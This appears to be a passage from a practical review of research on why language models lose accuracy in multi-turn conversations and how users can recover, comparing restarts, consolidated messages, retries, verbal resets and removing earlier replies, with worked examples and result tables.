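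The choice of problems also inflates the gains. The researchers kept problems that GPT-5-mini had failed in at least 60% of its ordinary conversations, usually three out of five, and then took up to 25 per task with the highest failure rates. Some of those problems were hard, but the model had failed others by chance. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will still fail at least three of five runs in 32% of cases. The problem then counts as difficult, although the model would probably solve it on the next try without any remedy, an effect known as regression to the mean.

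The researchers reused saved conversations and regenerated only the final reply. The ordinary condition therefore kept the old history, including any unlucky guess, while the joined message left that history out. Any new attempt would have produced part of the gain. Bad luck of this kind would matter less if both conditions had started afresh.

The selection also removes most of the conversations that were going well, which a restart can't improve. On the full code set, a related model, gpt-5.4-mini, solved 83.0% of problems in ordinary conversations, so no remedy could have added more than 17 points there. On the selected code problems, the joined message added 53 points.

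The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether the user's messages in failed conversations contained enough information to solve the problem, and removed the problems that didn't pass, which were three of 23 in maths and six of 25 in code. This is reasonable in a study of context pollution, but it hides a risk for someone who plans to paste her old messages together, because in those cases the joined message would have been incomplete too.

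The researchers ran gpt-5.4-mini on all 107 database problems to avoid the selection problem. The model scored 56.1% in ordinary conversations and 63.6% with the joined message, a net gain of eight problems that could easily be chance. It scored 94.4% when it received the original question in one message, so joining the messages recovered only about 20% of the loss.

This is far below the CONCAT result on the same kind of database problem, where GPT-4o recovered 96% of its loss. The models and procedures differ, but the wording of the message is a plausible explanation. Laban and colleagues told their simulated user to be brief and lazy and to write like someone in a hurry. When the San Diego and Microsoft researchers read the conversations, they found that the simulated user's rephrasing sometimes introduced ambiguity, altered a condition or dropped an important detail. GPT-5 flagged none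 of the 25 selected database problems as incomplete, but the researchers say it caught only clear cases.

Other results on the full database set also suggest that wording matters. Software that rewrote the user's messages as a clean specification, and kept any earlier work it judged correct, reached 75.7%. A user who restarts can therefore probably expect much less from pasting her messages together than from rewriting the request clearly.

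The net gain of eight problems may still understate the benefit to a real user, because it subtracts any problems that the ordinary conversation solved and the joined message did not. Someone who restarts only after a failure would not lose those problems. The joined message solved at least eight (17%) of the 47 problems that failed in ordinary conversation. In this respect the selected problems are closer to that user's situation than the full set is, since her conversations have also gone badly.

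### When a plain retry is enough

As a simpler option, Laban and colleagues also advise users to try again in a new conversation if time allows. The model may happen to start better even if the user repeats the same messages. Whether this is worthwhile depends on why the average score is low.

If a model solves a request with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to the researchers' invented models, which each attempt ten instructions and succeed 60% of the time on average. The user tries again after each failure.

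| How the ten instructions behave | One try | Two tries | Three tries | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six always succeed, four always fail | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Three always succeed, five succeed 60% of the time, two always fail | 60% | 72% | 77% | 80% |
| Three succeed 60% of the time, six succeed 70% of the time, one always fails | 60% | 80% | 86% | 90% |

In the bottom row, for example, a second try raises the success rate to 84% on three instructions and 91% on six but leaves the last one at 0%, for an average of about 80%. Real models in SHARDED conversations are closer to the bottom row than the top one.

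These gains assume that the user can recognise a right answer. She often can with a program or a database query, because she can run it and look at the result. If she can't tell which of two answers is right and picks at random, her success rate stays at 60%. Comparing the answers may help. Laban and colleagues note that Anthropic recommends running a prompt several times to check whether the outputs are consistent. If two independent conversations reach the same number, that is some evidence that it is correct, although both may have misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

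The tries also have to be at least nearly independent. Starting a new conversation meets this condition reasonably well, but asking again in the old one does not, because the model still has its earlier answer in context.

Retrying with the whole request in one message works better than giving it piece by piece again. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% in SHARDED, where the request is given piecemeal, and 90.9% in CONCAT, where it is given in a single message. A second piecemeal conversation would help most if every instruction had the same 59.1% chance of success, and even then the success rate after two tries would be only 83% (1 − 0.409²). For GPT-4o-mini, the best case after two piecemeal tries is 75%, against 84.4% for one CONCAT message. Even in the best case, the user would need a third piecemeal conversation to catch up with one CONCAT message.

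## Asking the model to disregard earlier messages, or removing them

A user who wants a fresh start may type "ignore everything above and start again" in the same conversation. The old text stays in the context, though, so it can still shape the answer if the model follows the instruction imperfectly. Deleting the old text prevents this.

### A wrong answer that the user takes back

Shnaidman (2026) tested such instructions in *Reset Is Not Recovery*. In each conversation, a user argues for a wrong answer to a factual question over several messages and then withdraws it. The study tested whether the model goes back to answering as it would have if the user had never argued for the wrong answer.

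The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions from many subjects. Shnaidman took 500 questions from each and picked one wrong option per question at random, before running any model. The user first says that this option might be the answer, then that she is pretty sure it is, and finally insists that it is definitely correct. The model answers after each message. The user then suggests that the model might ignore her earlier preference, and the repair is attempted in a final step.

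Four of the repairs keep the whole history:

- In an ordinary reset, the user asks the model to reset the conversation and ignore her earlier preference completely.
- In a retraction, she says that her earlier claim was wrong.
- In a system-level reset, the system prompt (standing instructions that the software places above the conversation) warns the model about incorrect pressure from the user.
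- In self-verification, she asks the model to check which option is correct before it answers.

Four other methods change the history. A neutral summary replaces it with a note that the conversation involved a factual question and that none of the user's claims count as verified. A rebuilt factual state replaces it with a short version containing the question and the options, without the user's earlier claims. Deletion leaves only the question, and truncation leaves the question and the request to reset.

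Shnaidman read off the probability that the model gave each option and rescaled these so that they added up to 1. The main measure is the residual probability of the wrong answer, which the paper calls the hysteresis gap:

Δ = p(w after the repair) − p(w in a clean conversation)

Here w is the wrong option the user pushed for. Subtracting the clean probability accounts for how likely the model was to choose that option without pressure. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Mistral-7B gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.091 in a clean conversation, 0.915 after the strongest pressure and 0.750 after an ordinary reset. The gap is therefore 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659.

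The experiment tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on two benchmarks. Averaged over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, the wrong option's probability was 0.101 in a clean conversation and 0.404 after an ordinary reset. After the reset, the models still chose the wrong option 41.2% of the time. In 27.0% of cases, a model that was right in the clean conversation was wrong after the pressure and the reset.

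The length of the conversation doesn't explain this, because equally long histories without the wrong answer produced a gap of −0.007. Merely mentioning the wrong answer explains some of it. The gap was 0.165 when the earlier text presented that option only as something some people mention, and still 0.072 when the text explicitly labeled it unsupported or incorrect.

### Which repairs worked

For the strict test of recovery, Shnaidman compared each pair's averages after a repair with its averages in a clean conversation. A pair passed only if it met all five conditions:

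- The gap was no larger than 0.025 in either direction.
- Accuracy was at most 0.010 lower.
- The probability of the correct answer was at most 0.025 lower.
- The entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly the model spreads them over the options, was at most 0.100 higher.
- The probability of the model's favourite option was at most 0.100 lower.

| Repair | What remains of the history | Pairs that passed |
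|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | All of it | 2 of 14 |
| Retraction | All of it | 2 of 14 |
| System-level reset | All of it | 2 of 14 |
| Self-verification | All of it | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A two-message note | 11 of 14 |
| Rebuilt factual state | A short form | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion | Nothing | 14 of 14 |
| Truncation | Nothing | 14 of 14 |

Verbal repairs are more useful than these counts suggest. On TruthfulQA, an ordinary reset cut the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong option from 0.926 to 0.107, close to the 0.096 measured in a clean conversation. That pair still misses the accuracy condition, because the model scored 66.6% after the reset and 70.0% in a clean conversation. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the same model's probability of giving the wrong option was 0.343 after the same request. Asking a model to disregard something sometimes works, but a user can't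 know in advance when it will.

Deletion was almost guaranteed a perfect score, because its prompt has the same wording as the clean prompt. The results for the neutral summary and the rebuilt state are more informative, because they show that a short text can usually replace the history. The summary fell short in three pairs and the rebuilt state in two, although neither identifies the option the user had pressed for. The most likely reason is that any change of wording shifts a model's answers a little, and the test allows very little shift.

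Removing only part of the history left most of the gap in place. Shnaidman took five pairs with large gaps and deleted the user's three pressuring messages one at a time. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest message, 0.278 with only the weakest one left, and 0.001 with all three gone. Some chat programs let a user edit an earlier message and continue from there, which drops everything after it. This evidence suggests going back to the point before the mistake first appeared, even if it did more obvious damage later.

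Shnaidman kept the conversation history and added a block of trusted evidence to the final message. Average accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after an ordinary reset, and the share of answers that followed the user's wrong claim fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. This shows that a model can recover with the old text still present, but the evidence came from the benchmarks' own reference answers, so the message largely gave the model the solution. The method is useful to someone who can look up the disputed fact, such as a price or a date, and state it with its source, but not to someone who was relying on the model for the answer.

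### How far this applies to a lost conversation

The models in this experiment are small, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and several generations old. Larger models may follow a retraction better. Among the Qwen models, the gap on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.634 for the smallest to 0.262 at 7 billion parameters, but it did not shrink further at 14 billion, where it was 0.272. The questions were also factual and multiple-choice, and the user's messages followed a template. Shnaidman reports that exploratory runs with free-form answers gave weaker and less consistent results.

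A more important difference is the source of the error. In Shnaidman's experiment the user introduced it, whereas in a typical lost conversation the model guessed wrong and built on its guess. Shnaidman's histories contain both the user's claims and the answers the model gave under pressure, so the experiment can't separate deference to the user from consistency with earlier answers. Separating the two would require removing the model's replies while keeping the user's messages. A mistake that the user never endorsed might be easier to correct.

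### Leaving out the model's own replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the model's earlier replies, a method now known as assistant omission. They kept all the user's messages and replaced each earlier reply with the placeholder "Response provided". The system prompt explained the placeholder and instructed the model to answer only the latest message.

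They also looked for context pollution in real conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote replies for 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each reply for harm carried over from earlier ones. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), in 59 of the 150 conversations (39.3%). The most common fault, found in 39 replies, was following the task or assumptions of an earlier reply instead of the user's latest request. Another 30 reused faulty or unsuitable code, and 27 repeated a factual error.

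In one of their examples, a user asked Qwen3, a smaller model, for a paper on novels with child narrators, and it included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then supplied an essay that mentions neither book and asked for an abstract of it, but the abstract named both. When the researchers omitted the model's earlier replies, the mistake disappeared.

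The percentages depend on a model's judgement, although the researchers checked some of the flagged replies by hand. As a control, they took the 96 replies with the three most common faults, replaced the replies before them with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude flagged none of the new replies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply can hardly carry over a mistake from a random encyclopedia passage. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in the earlier ones. It had apparently mistaken the filler for its own work, which may partly explain why models rely so heavily on earlier replies.

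Tasks with known answers give firmer evidence, and most of it favours omission. On 103 sharded maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that omission recovered part of the lost accuracy. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested omission on the full set of 107 database problems, where gpt-5.4-mini scored 69.2% with it and 56.1% without. This net gain of 14 problems recovered about a third of the loss from spreading out the request. Omission also did slightly better than joining the user's messages into one, which scored 63.6%.

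The replacement test by Li and colleagues is less favourable. The average gain was small, and although four of the five models improved, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1. The placeholder may explain some of this. Huang and colleagues told the model what their placeholder meant, whereas Li and colleagues used only "Acknowledged", which looks like the model's own reply and may lead it to write a similar one.

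Omitting the model's earlier replies can also make new ones worse in ordinary use. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare replies in 350 real conversations, omission lowered quality modestly overall, partly because some requests refer to something the model wrote. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked better. Quality was comparable to that with the full history for three of the four models, and the new replies were about 25% shorter. A summary shows that the model answered a question but leaves out most of the material that a later reply might copy.

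### Adding a correction to the history, or replacing the history with it

The comparisons so far have mixed two changes, since a new conversation both removes the old text and gives the model a better statement of the task. *Agentic Context Management* comes close to separating them. A second model analysed each conversation, writing a clean list of the user's requirements and judging which earlier work met them. The researchers then either appended this analysis to the old history or replaced the history with it.

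They tested this with GPT-5-mini on the small sets of difficult problems described earlier. The figures are percentages correct.

| What the model sees before its last reply | Math | Code | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old history | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| Old history with the analysis appended | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| Analysis instead of the history, one run | 75.0 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
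| Analysis instead of the history, mean of three more runs | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

Replacing the history scored 5.3 to 11.8 points higher than appending to it on code, and 6.7 to 16.0 points higher on database queries. The researchers took this to suggest that the old text does harm even when a correction follows it.

The evidence for that is thin. Appending was tested in only one run, and 5.3 points on code is one problem out of 19. The three additional runs used a version of the software with limits on when it resets, but the researchers say these limits had no effect on these tasks. The two replacement rows therefore show much the same treatment, yet they differ by 9.3 points on database queries. The comparison also isn't perfectly clean, because the appended text lists the model's errors and the replacement doesn't.

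On maths, replacing the history did no better than appending to it. Maths is a poor test, though, because the analysis sometimes contains the answer, as 47% of the maths analyses did in a related test with three other models.

A larger comparison used the same three models on up to 50 difficult problems per task. Averaged over the four tasks, gpt-5.4 scored 77.0% when a good analysis was appended to the old history and 77.2% when it replaced that history. The corresponding scores were 67.0% and 68.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 73.8% and 74.3% for Kimi-K2.6. Deleting the old text therefore added at most 1.4 points once the analysis was in the context. With the old history alone, the models scored between 51.3% and 60.4%.

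This seems hard to reconcile with Shnaidman's results, where only removing the earlier messages worked reliably unless the user supplied the answer. The results probably differ because of what the last message adds. "Ignore my earlier preference" gives the model no new information about the task, while the appended analysis lists every requirement and identifies the mistakes. A user who stays in the old conversation should therefore write out what is wrong and what she wants, rather than only asking the model to start again.

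The analysis was worse when the model writing it could see the old replies. When it saw them while listing the user's requirements, scores for the appended version fell from 80% to 40% on maths, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database queries. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had said did not eliminate the difference. These are again single runs on small sets, but they suggest that newer models also have trouble disregarding text in their context.

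### Removing one passage at a time

If a few sentences cause most of the harm, a user might hope to delete those and keep the rest. The San Diego and Microsoft researchers tested how the harm is distributed, using 111 passages that models had written in 30 sharded conversations. For each passage, they generated the final reply many times with it and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. They counted a passage as harmful if removing it raised accuracy.

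Removing a passage raised accuracy by an average of only 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most passages had almost no effect, but removing one changed accuracy by at least 0.25, up or down, in 16 cases, compared with the 9.3 expected from random variation alone.

The controls suggest the method can detect real effects. When the researchers planted a false statement in a conversation, removing it raised accuracy by 0.368. When they planted the full requirements together with the correct query, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.447.

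The average may understate the harm, because a model often repeats a mistake. If a wrong assumption appears in three replies, deleting it from one leaves the other two. Results from Li and colleagues, who replaced whole replies one at a time, are consistent with this. Of the 151 conversations that improved after at least one replacement, 100 improved when any one of several replies was replaced.

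Nobody has a dependable way to find the harmful passages beforehand. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's attention to a reply did not distinguish the replies that did harm from those that made no difference. Both research groups identified harmful text only by removing it and comparing the new answer with a known correct one. Users usually don't have a correct answer to compare against, so deleting everything and restating the request is usually more practical than searching for the harmful text.

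### A warning in advance and a lower temperature

Software developers can also try to prevent the problem with settings that don't change the conversation history, but neither of the two that Laban and colleagues tried on GPT-4o helped much. Telling the model that the user might leave things out recovered only about 3% of the loss from FULL to SHARDED, compared with roughly half for a recap. The model gets this hint before anything has gone wrong, but the hint doesn't supply the missing requirements or remove a bad guess the model has already made.

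Most of the unreliability in SHARDED remained when the temperature was lowered to 0. The first message is still incomplete, so the model has to fill the gaps. A low temperature may even make a retry less useful, because the model is more likely to make the same guess if the user sends the same messages again.

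## Writing the consolidated message

A user who restarts has to put everything she asked for into one message. Her requirements are scattered over the old conversation, some have changed since she wrote them, and the model's guesses are mixed in with them. The procedure below combines the instructions that *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* gives to its requirement-listing model with the checks that Laban and colleagues applied to their test problems.

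### The procedure

1. Collect the user's own messages in order, without the model's replies. Any table, code or example she pasted in belongs with them.
2. Merge the messages into one list, with one requirement per line. Reword for clarity, but keep numbers, names, formulas, examples and exceptions exactly as they were. If she wants several separate results, number them.
3. Where a later message changes an earlier one, keep only the later version. Delete whatever she withdrew.
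4. Arrange the list so that it opens with the goal, followed by the inputs, the constraints and the output format.
5. Add any decision of the model's that she accepted, under a label such as "Already decided".
6. Check the list against the old messages.
7. Send it as the first message of a new conversation.

The output format is easy to forget. The programs mentioned earlier waited for typed input because the instructions didn't fully specify the format, and the researchers fixed this by asking for exactly one function that takes its inputs as arguments. A user who needs a single number, a table with certain columns or a letter under 200 words should say so, even if it seemed obvious in the old conversation.

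Accepted decisions need their own step because the user's messages don't always contain them. If the model proposed sorting the stores by revenue and the user replied "good, do that", only the model's message mentions revenue. Labeling the decision as accepted shows the new model that it is fixed, and helps the user find it again if it turns out to be a bad one.

The consolidated message should present a suggestion as decided only if the user explicitly approved it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* describes models taking a user's fragmentary follow-up as confirmation of their earlier assumptions when she meant it as a correction. In the paper, software compared failed conversations with successful requests and derived guidelines for interpreting what users mean. One guideline is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with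 it. Someone rereading her own conversation can apply the same rule and treat any suggestion she let pass as still undecided.

She should go through her old messages one by one to make sure no requirement is missing from the list. She should also be able to trace each line of the list to a message in which she asked for it or, for the lines under "Already decided", agreed to it.

A consolidated message can cover every topic in the conversation and still leave out a requirement. Laban and colleagues used a language model to check whether their shards held all the information in the original instruction. One example they gave the model concerns Asian countries with a larger population than any country in Africa. The shards in that example mention Asian countries, population size and a comparison with Africa, but not that the Asian country's population must be larger, so the question can't be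 answered from them.

This check doesn't take long. Laban and colleagues needed one to three minutes to inspect and edit each set of shards that a model had prepared.

### The pastry conversation, restated

The table follows the earlier conversation about Andrew's pastries turn by turn.

| Turn | What the simulated user said | What Llama 3.1 8B did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate the total calories in Andrew's pastries | Assumed four kinds (a croissant, a mille-feuille, a tiramisu strip and an apple square) and made up calories for each |
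| 2 | He made 200 mini cinnamon rolls | Added a fifth kind at a guessed 85 calories each, 17,000 in all |
| 3 | He also baked 300 mini blueberry muffins | Added a sixth kind at a guessed 120 calories each, 36,000 in all |
| 4 | A mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one | Applied this to the four invented pastries |
| 5 | A normal cinnamon roll has about 600 calories | Worked out 200 calories per mini roll, 40,000 in all |
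| 6 | A normal blueberry muffin has about 450 calories | Worked out 150 calories per mini muffin, 45,000 in all, and stopped there |

The model invented pastries before the user had named any real ones, and in its second reply it treated them as an established total to which it was adding the rolls. The final answer doesn't include the invented pastries, and the model's last two calculations are both correct. It had every number it needed, but it answered only the user's latest message, which was about muffins, and lost track of her request for a total five messages earlier.

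A consolidated message puts the goal next to the numbers:

> Calculate the total calories in all the pastries Andrew made, and give the answer as one number. He made 200 mini cinnamon rolls, 300 mini blueberry muffins and no other pastries. A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories, and a normal blueberry muffin has 450. A mini pastry has one third of the calories of a normal one.

A mini roll has 600 / 3 = 200 calories and a mini muffin has 450 / 3 = 150, so the answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000.

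Two lines in this message are new. The user had never said that Andrew made no other pastries, and the model filled that gap with croissants. She had also never said she wanted one number for both kinds together, because "total" seemed to cover it. Both lines come from seeing how the first conversation failed, and only someone who knows the facts can add them. If Andrew had also made a tray of scones, the line about other pastries would introduce a new error.

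### Who should write it

Laban and colleagues suggest that the user ask the model, in the conversation that has gone wrong, to consolidate everything she has told it so far, then take the reply to a new conversation. This is quick, and it makes sense to ask for what she said rather than a summary of the whole exchange. However, they didn't test the method, and later results give some reason for caution.

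The main finding is that the analysis of a conversation got worse when the model listing the user's requirements could see the assistant's replies. The table gives the full comparison, in percent correct.

| How the model prepared the analysis | Math | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements listed from the user's messages only, then a review of the replies | 80 | 53 | 32 |
| The same two steps, with the replies visible throughout | 40 | 11 | 8 |
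| One step, with the replies visible | 55 | 21 | 4 |
| No analysis | 60 | 16 | 4 |

When the model could see the old replies, the two-step analysis did worse than no analysis on maths and code. The San Diego and Microsoft researchers call the pollution contagious because a model that reads the old replies to report what the user wants adopts some of their assumptions. They suggest that the two-step version did worse than the one-step version because its second step treated a faulty list of requirements as true. If so, a mistake may do more damage when listed as a requirement than it did in the conversation, because the new model gets no sign that it might be wrong.

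These results come from single runs on the small sets of difficult problems. The code score was 11% (two problems) and 16% without any analysis (three problems), a difference of only one problem. The fall on maths from 80% to 40% is eight problems, which is less likely to be chance.

In this test, the old conversation was also still in the context, which it would not be after a restart. A second test comes closer to a restart because the analysis replaced the conversation. The researchers also tried to solve the problem by telling the model to list the user's requirements with their sources and to treat anything from the assistant as a hypothesis. Accuracy was still only 42% on maths, 23% on code and 31% on database queries, compared with 67%, 46% and 54% when the model listing the requirements never saw the assistant's replies. Each figure is based on about 7 to 13 problems, so a gap of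 23 points may be a difference of two or three problems. Still, accuracy was lower on all three tasks, and the instruction was more careful than anything a user is likely to type.

Seeing the replies doesn't always make the result worse. *Intent Mismatch* also uses a rewriting model that reads the whole conversation, and reports a substantial recovery when the model follows guidelines derived from earlier failures. When the San Diego and Microsoft researchers tried something similar, guidelines learned from earlier cases raised the score on database queries from 31% to 46%, compared with 54% without the replies, but did almost nothing for code. A user in a chat window doesn't have such guidelines.

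Asking for a faithful summary of the conversation is probably worse than asking for the requirements. The same researchers had a model condense each conversation turn by turn, with instructions to preserve its content. On the full set of database problems, the answering model scored 53.3% with the summaries and 56.1% with the untouched history. When the condensing model made two calls per turn instead of one, the score was 47.7%, but so was the score in a repeat of the one-call version, so the second call may have made no difference. None of these differences from the untouched history is statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the summaries didn't help. On 100 code problems, the answering model scored 79% and 80% with summaries, against 83% with the untouched history.

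The researchers also searched 340 summaries for places where the condensing model had pointed out a mistake by the assistant, and found none. The model had not been told to look for mistakes, so this is weak evidence about whether it could have spotted them. But it does show that, by default, a faithful summary of a conversation that contains a wrong assumption will repeat the assumption.

Suppose the user in the pastry conversation had asked Llama for a summary after the sixth message, and the summary had included one each of the four pastries from Llama's first reply. A new model working from that summary would add 250 + 320 + 84 + 125 = 779 calories and answer 85,779. That is less than 1% too high, and a user who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

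For a request of five or six short messages, the simplest solution is for the user to write the list herself. For a longer one, she can open a new conversation, paste in only her own messages and ask the model to merge them:

> Below are the messages I sent to an assistant, in order. Merge them into one complete request. Keep all numbers, names, formats and examples exactly as I gave them. Where a later message changes an earlier one, keep only the later version. Do not add anything I did not say. List anything unclear or contradictory separately. Do not carry out the request.

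Most of this wording follows the instructions that the San Diego and Microsoft researchers gave their model. The last two sentences are additions meant to point out problems to the user and stop the model from answering at once. She then checks the list, corrects it, and sends it in another new conversation. If she continued in the conversation that produced the list, any mistake she had corrected would still be in the context.

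We can only infer that this is safer, because in the experiments the software wrote the list and used it without showing it to anyone. A person who reads the lost model's summary before using it may catch the croissant error herself, and then Laban and colleagues' shortcut does no harm. But after reading that model's assumptions for several turns, she may mistake some of them for her own.

The safer variant also has a weakness. A message such as "use the second option, but shorter" can't be understood without the reply it refers to, and the researchers did not measure how well their method handles such messages. The user has to replace "the second option" with the text of that option before pasting the message.

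Rewriting can also lose details even when the model sees only the user's words. ERGO, a program that has a model rewrite the user's earlier messages, scored 12% on the difficult database problems, compared with 32% for joining the messages. On actions, it scored somewhere between 43.5% and 52.2%, compared with 87% for joining them. The San Diego and Microsoft researchers attribute the low scores to paraphrasing that changed or compressed the user's exact wording. The test sets are again small, but the results are a good reason to insist on exact numbers and names, and not to skip the check.

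Using a strong model for the merging probably helps. When the researchers tried five different models as the analyst with the same answering model, all five raised its accuracy, by amounts ranging from 12.9 points with GPT-4o-mini to 39.9 points with Kimi-K2.6. Part of that difference is unrelated to merging, because GPT-4o-mini found no fault in about a quarter of cases and left those conversations unchanged.

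### How a consolidated message goes wrong

If the consolidated message leaves out a requirement, the new model will usually fill the gap with a plausible guess, just as the old one did. If the first answer already depends on that guess, the user should add the missing fact to the consolidated message and send it all again in another new conversation. Supplying the fact in a second message would put her back in the situation she restarted to escape.

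The consolidated message can still contain contradictions when one change affects several lines. One of Laban and colleagues' tasks asks for a 35-minute playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5. Suppose the user had later extended it to 45 minutes. Replacing 35 with 45 follows the rule that later statements win, but the times for the two artists still add up to 35, so the model has to ignore one of the three figures or add ten minutes by other artists. The user may notice that the answer meets one requirement and violates another, or that the model resolves the conflict differently in two new conversations. After changing any figure, she should check for others that depended on it.

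If the message presents one of the old model's assumptions as the user's wish, the same detail will turn up in the new conversation. A model that has never seen the old text could only get the idea that a mini cinnamon roll has 85 calories from the message. When a mistake survives a restart unchanged, the message is therefore the first place to look. Such an assumption is recognizable in the list because it can't be traced to anything the user wrote.

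The message can also be as vague as the request that opened the first conversation. Common signs are phrases like "as we discussed", "the usual format" or "the improved version", which refer to text that isn't in the new conversation. A word that the user never defined is harder to spot. In the database task, a message that asks for the large stores and lists the columns to return looks complete, but it doesn't define "large". The answers then tend to vary between new conversations, or to be wrong in the same way as before.

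Better wording can't fix this last problem if the user never gave the information. *Intent Mismatch* explains why using information theory. If she left out a constraint, the conversation doesn't contain it, and a model can only go by what a typical user would want. The researchers address this by drawing on past conversations with the same user. Someone writing her own message can add what is missing, as with the line about Andrew's other pastries.

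### Whether to list failed attempts

Some related results suggest caution about telling the new model what went wrong last time, even though the aim is to keep it from repeating the mistake. No experiment described here isolates the effect of listing failed attempts in a new conversation.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, with wrong answers already in the context. Some of those answers came from the user and some from the model's own earlier turns. When the models chose wrongly, more than 75% of their choices repeated a mistake from the context. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would repeat a single earlier mistake about a third of the time, or more often if the context held several different mistakes. The models' answers also varied less over 50 attempts when the context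 already contained an answer, whether right or wrong.

Old reasoning may influence a model even more than an old answer given without reasoning. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a short note naming the right option corrected 80.2% of a model's wrong answers when its earlier reasoning was absent, but only 23.3% when the researchers replayed that reasoning as the model's previous turn. A note that also explained why the option was right corrected 71.4% even when the old reasoning was included.

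Labelling the earlier reasoning as someone else's work doesn't seem to reduce its influence on the model. On questions the model had first answered correctly, replaying its reasoning made it less likely to follow a misleading note. The protection was almost the same when the researchers labelled the reasoning as another participant's solution (22.2 points, against 22.3 for the model's own). If this also holds for wrong reasoning, pasting an old answer into the new message under the heading "a colleague's failed attempt" would carry over much of the problem.

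In both experiments, the earlier text was part of the conversation rather than an item on a list of errors. The San Diego and Microsoft researchers came closer to testing such a list. When they gave the model only the list of requirements, it solved 63% of the difficult code problems and 40% of the database problems. When they added a review of what the assistant had got right and wrong, it solved 53% and 32%. This is weak evidence that a critique does harm, because the difference is two problems on each task, from single runs, and the old conversation was still in the context. But the results show no sign that a critique helps.

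In one version of their software, the researchers told the model that prepared the new context to leave out all descriptions of errors. Another version included them, and in tests on real conversations, a judge model mostly preferred the resulting replies to those written with the full history. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the descriptions helped.

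One of those real conversations shows when a failure is worth mentioning. A user trying to build a Java program kept getting the same error after following the assistant's advice. When the researchers removed the assistant's earlier replies, the model's advice was to install a package and check his Java version, both of which he had already done. When the new context included what he had tried, the model suggested other causes. The researchers picked this case because it favours their method, but the failure was worth mentioning because "I installed the package and the error is the same" is a fact about the user's computer that any correct answer has to fit. A message like "Your last answer was 45,000" gives the new model no such information about the pastries.

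A user can usually turn a remark about an earlier mistake into a requirement. If the last answer left out the cinnamon rolls, she can ask for the total of the rolls and muffins together. She can write that size means the number of products when an earlier query sorted stores by floor area. The model in the new conversation then gets the correction without the faulty answer or query.

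## What a restart throws away, and when continuing is better

A consolidated message includes the user's requirements but not the model's earlier work. Restarting loses nothing useful on a school arithmetic problem, because the old replies contain only wrong answers, but if the user is halfway through editing a report, the old replies may contain most of it.

### Self-contained and referential turns

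*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* classifies turns by what a correct reply depends on. A turn is self-contained if the user's messages so far contain enough information to answer it. The last turn of the pastry conversation was self-contained because the user had supplied every number. A turn is referential if the correct reply depends on something that exists only in the model's earlier replies. For example, "Sharpen sentence 2" is referential if the model wrote sentence 2.

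Some referential turns are "stateful" in the paper's terminology, meaning that they depend on the state of an outside system. For example, a support agent may have looked up whether a customer's phone has roaming switched on, and the answer appears only on the agent's side of the transcript.

The wording of a message can be misleading about whether the model needs its earlier replies to answer it. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for code to cluster data with a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to another method. The user's messages alone were enough to write the new version, even though the second sounds like a request to edit the old code. The model wrote the code correctly when the researchers removed its previous reply. With that reply in context, it copied a distance setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Another user asked for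 citations and then wrote "The second one is not working." In that case, the model would need to see the citations it gave.

Huang and colleagues estimate that a model could answer 36.4% of messages in real conversations from the current message alone. The share of self-contained turns, as defined above, is probably higher because that definition also lets the model use the user's earlier messages.

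Opening a new conversation and typing only the next request is still a bad idea. When Huang and colleagues gave four models only the current message, the replies got substantially worse. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping the full history. If a user carries only one old reply into the new conversation, it should usually be the most recent good one.

### What may exist only in the old conversation

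Drafts and versions of a program are the easiest losses to notice, because the user can't continue without them. If the model has searched the web, run a test or queried a database, the results may also exist only in the old transcript.

Background is easier to forget. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes an engineer who has spent 12 turns trying to speed up a program that processes 10 GB files. A run takes 45 minutes and has to fit into a one-hour maintenance window. To ask about a different programming language in a new conversation, the engineer has to restate the file size, run time, time limit and data layout, along with every optimization tried and its result. The researchers call this tedious and warn that people may forget critical details.

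A restart can also lose the reasons for decisions. If the user asks in the new message for the data to be stored in plain files but doesn't mention that the office has no database server, the model may recommend a database. It may also propose an option the user has already rejected. The user can usually prevent both by stating the constraint behind the decision, which is shorter and safer than describing the rejected proposal.

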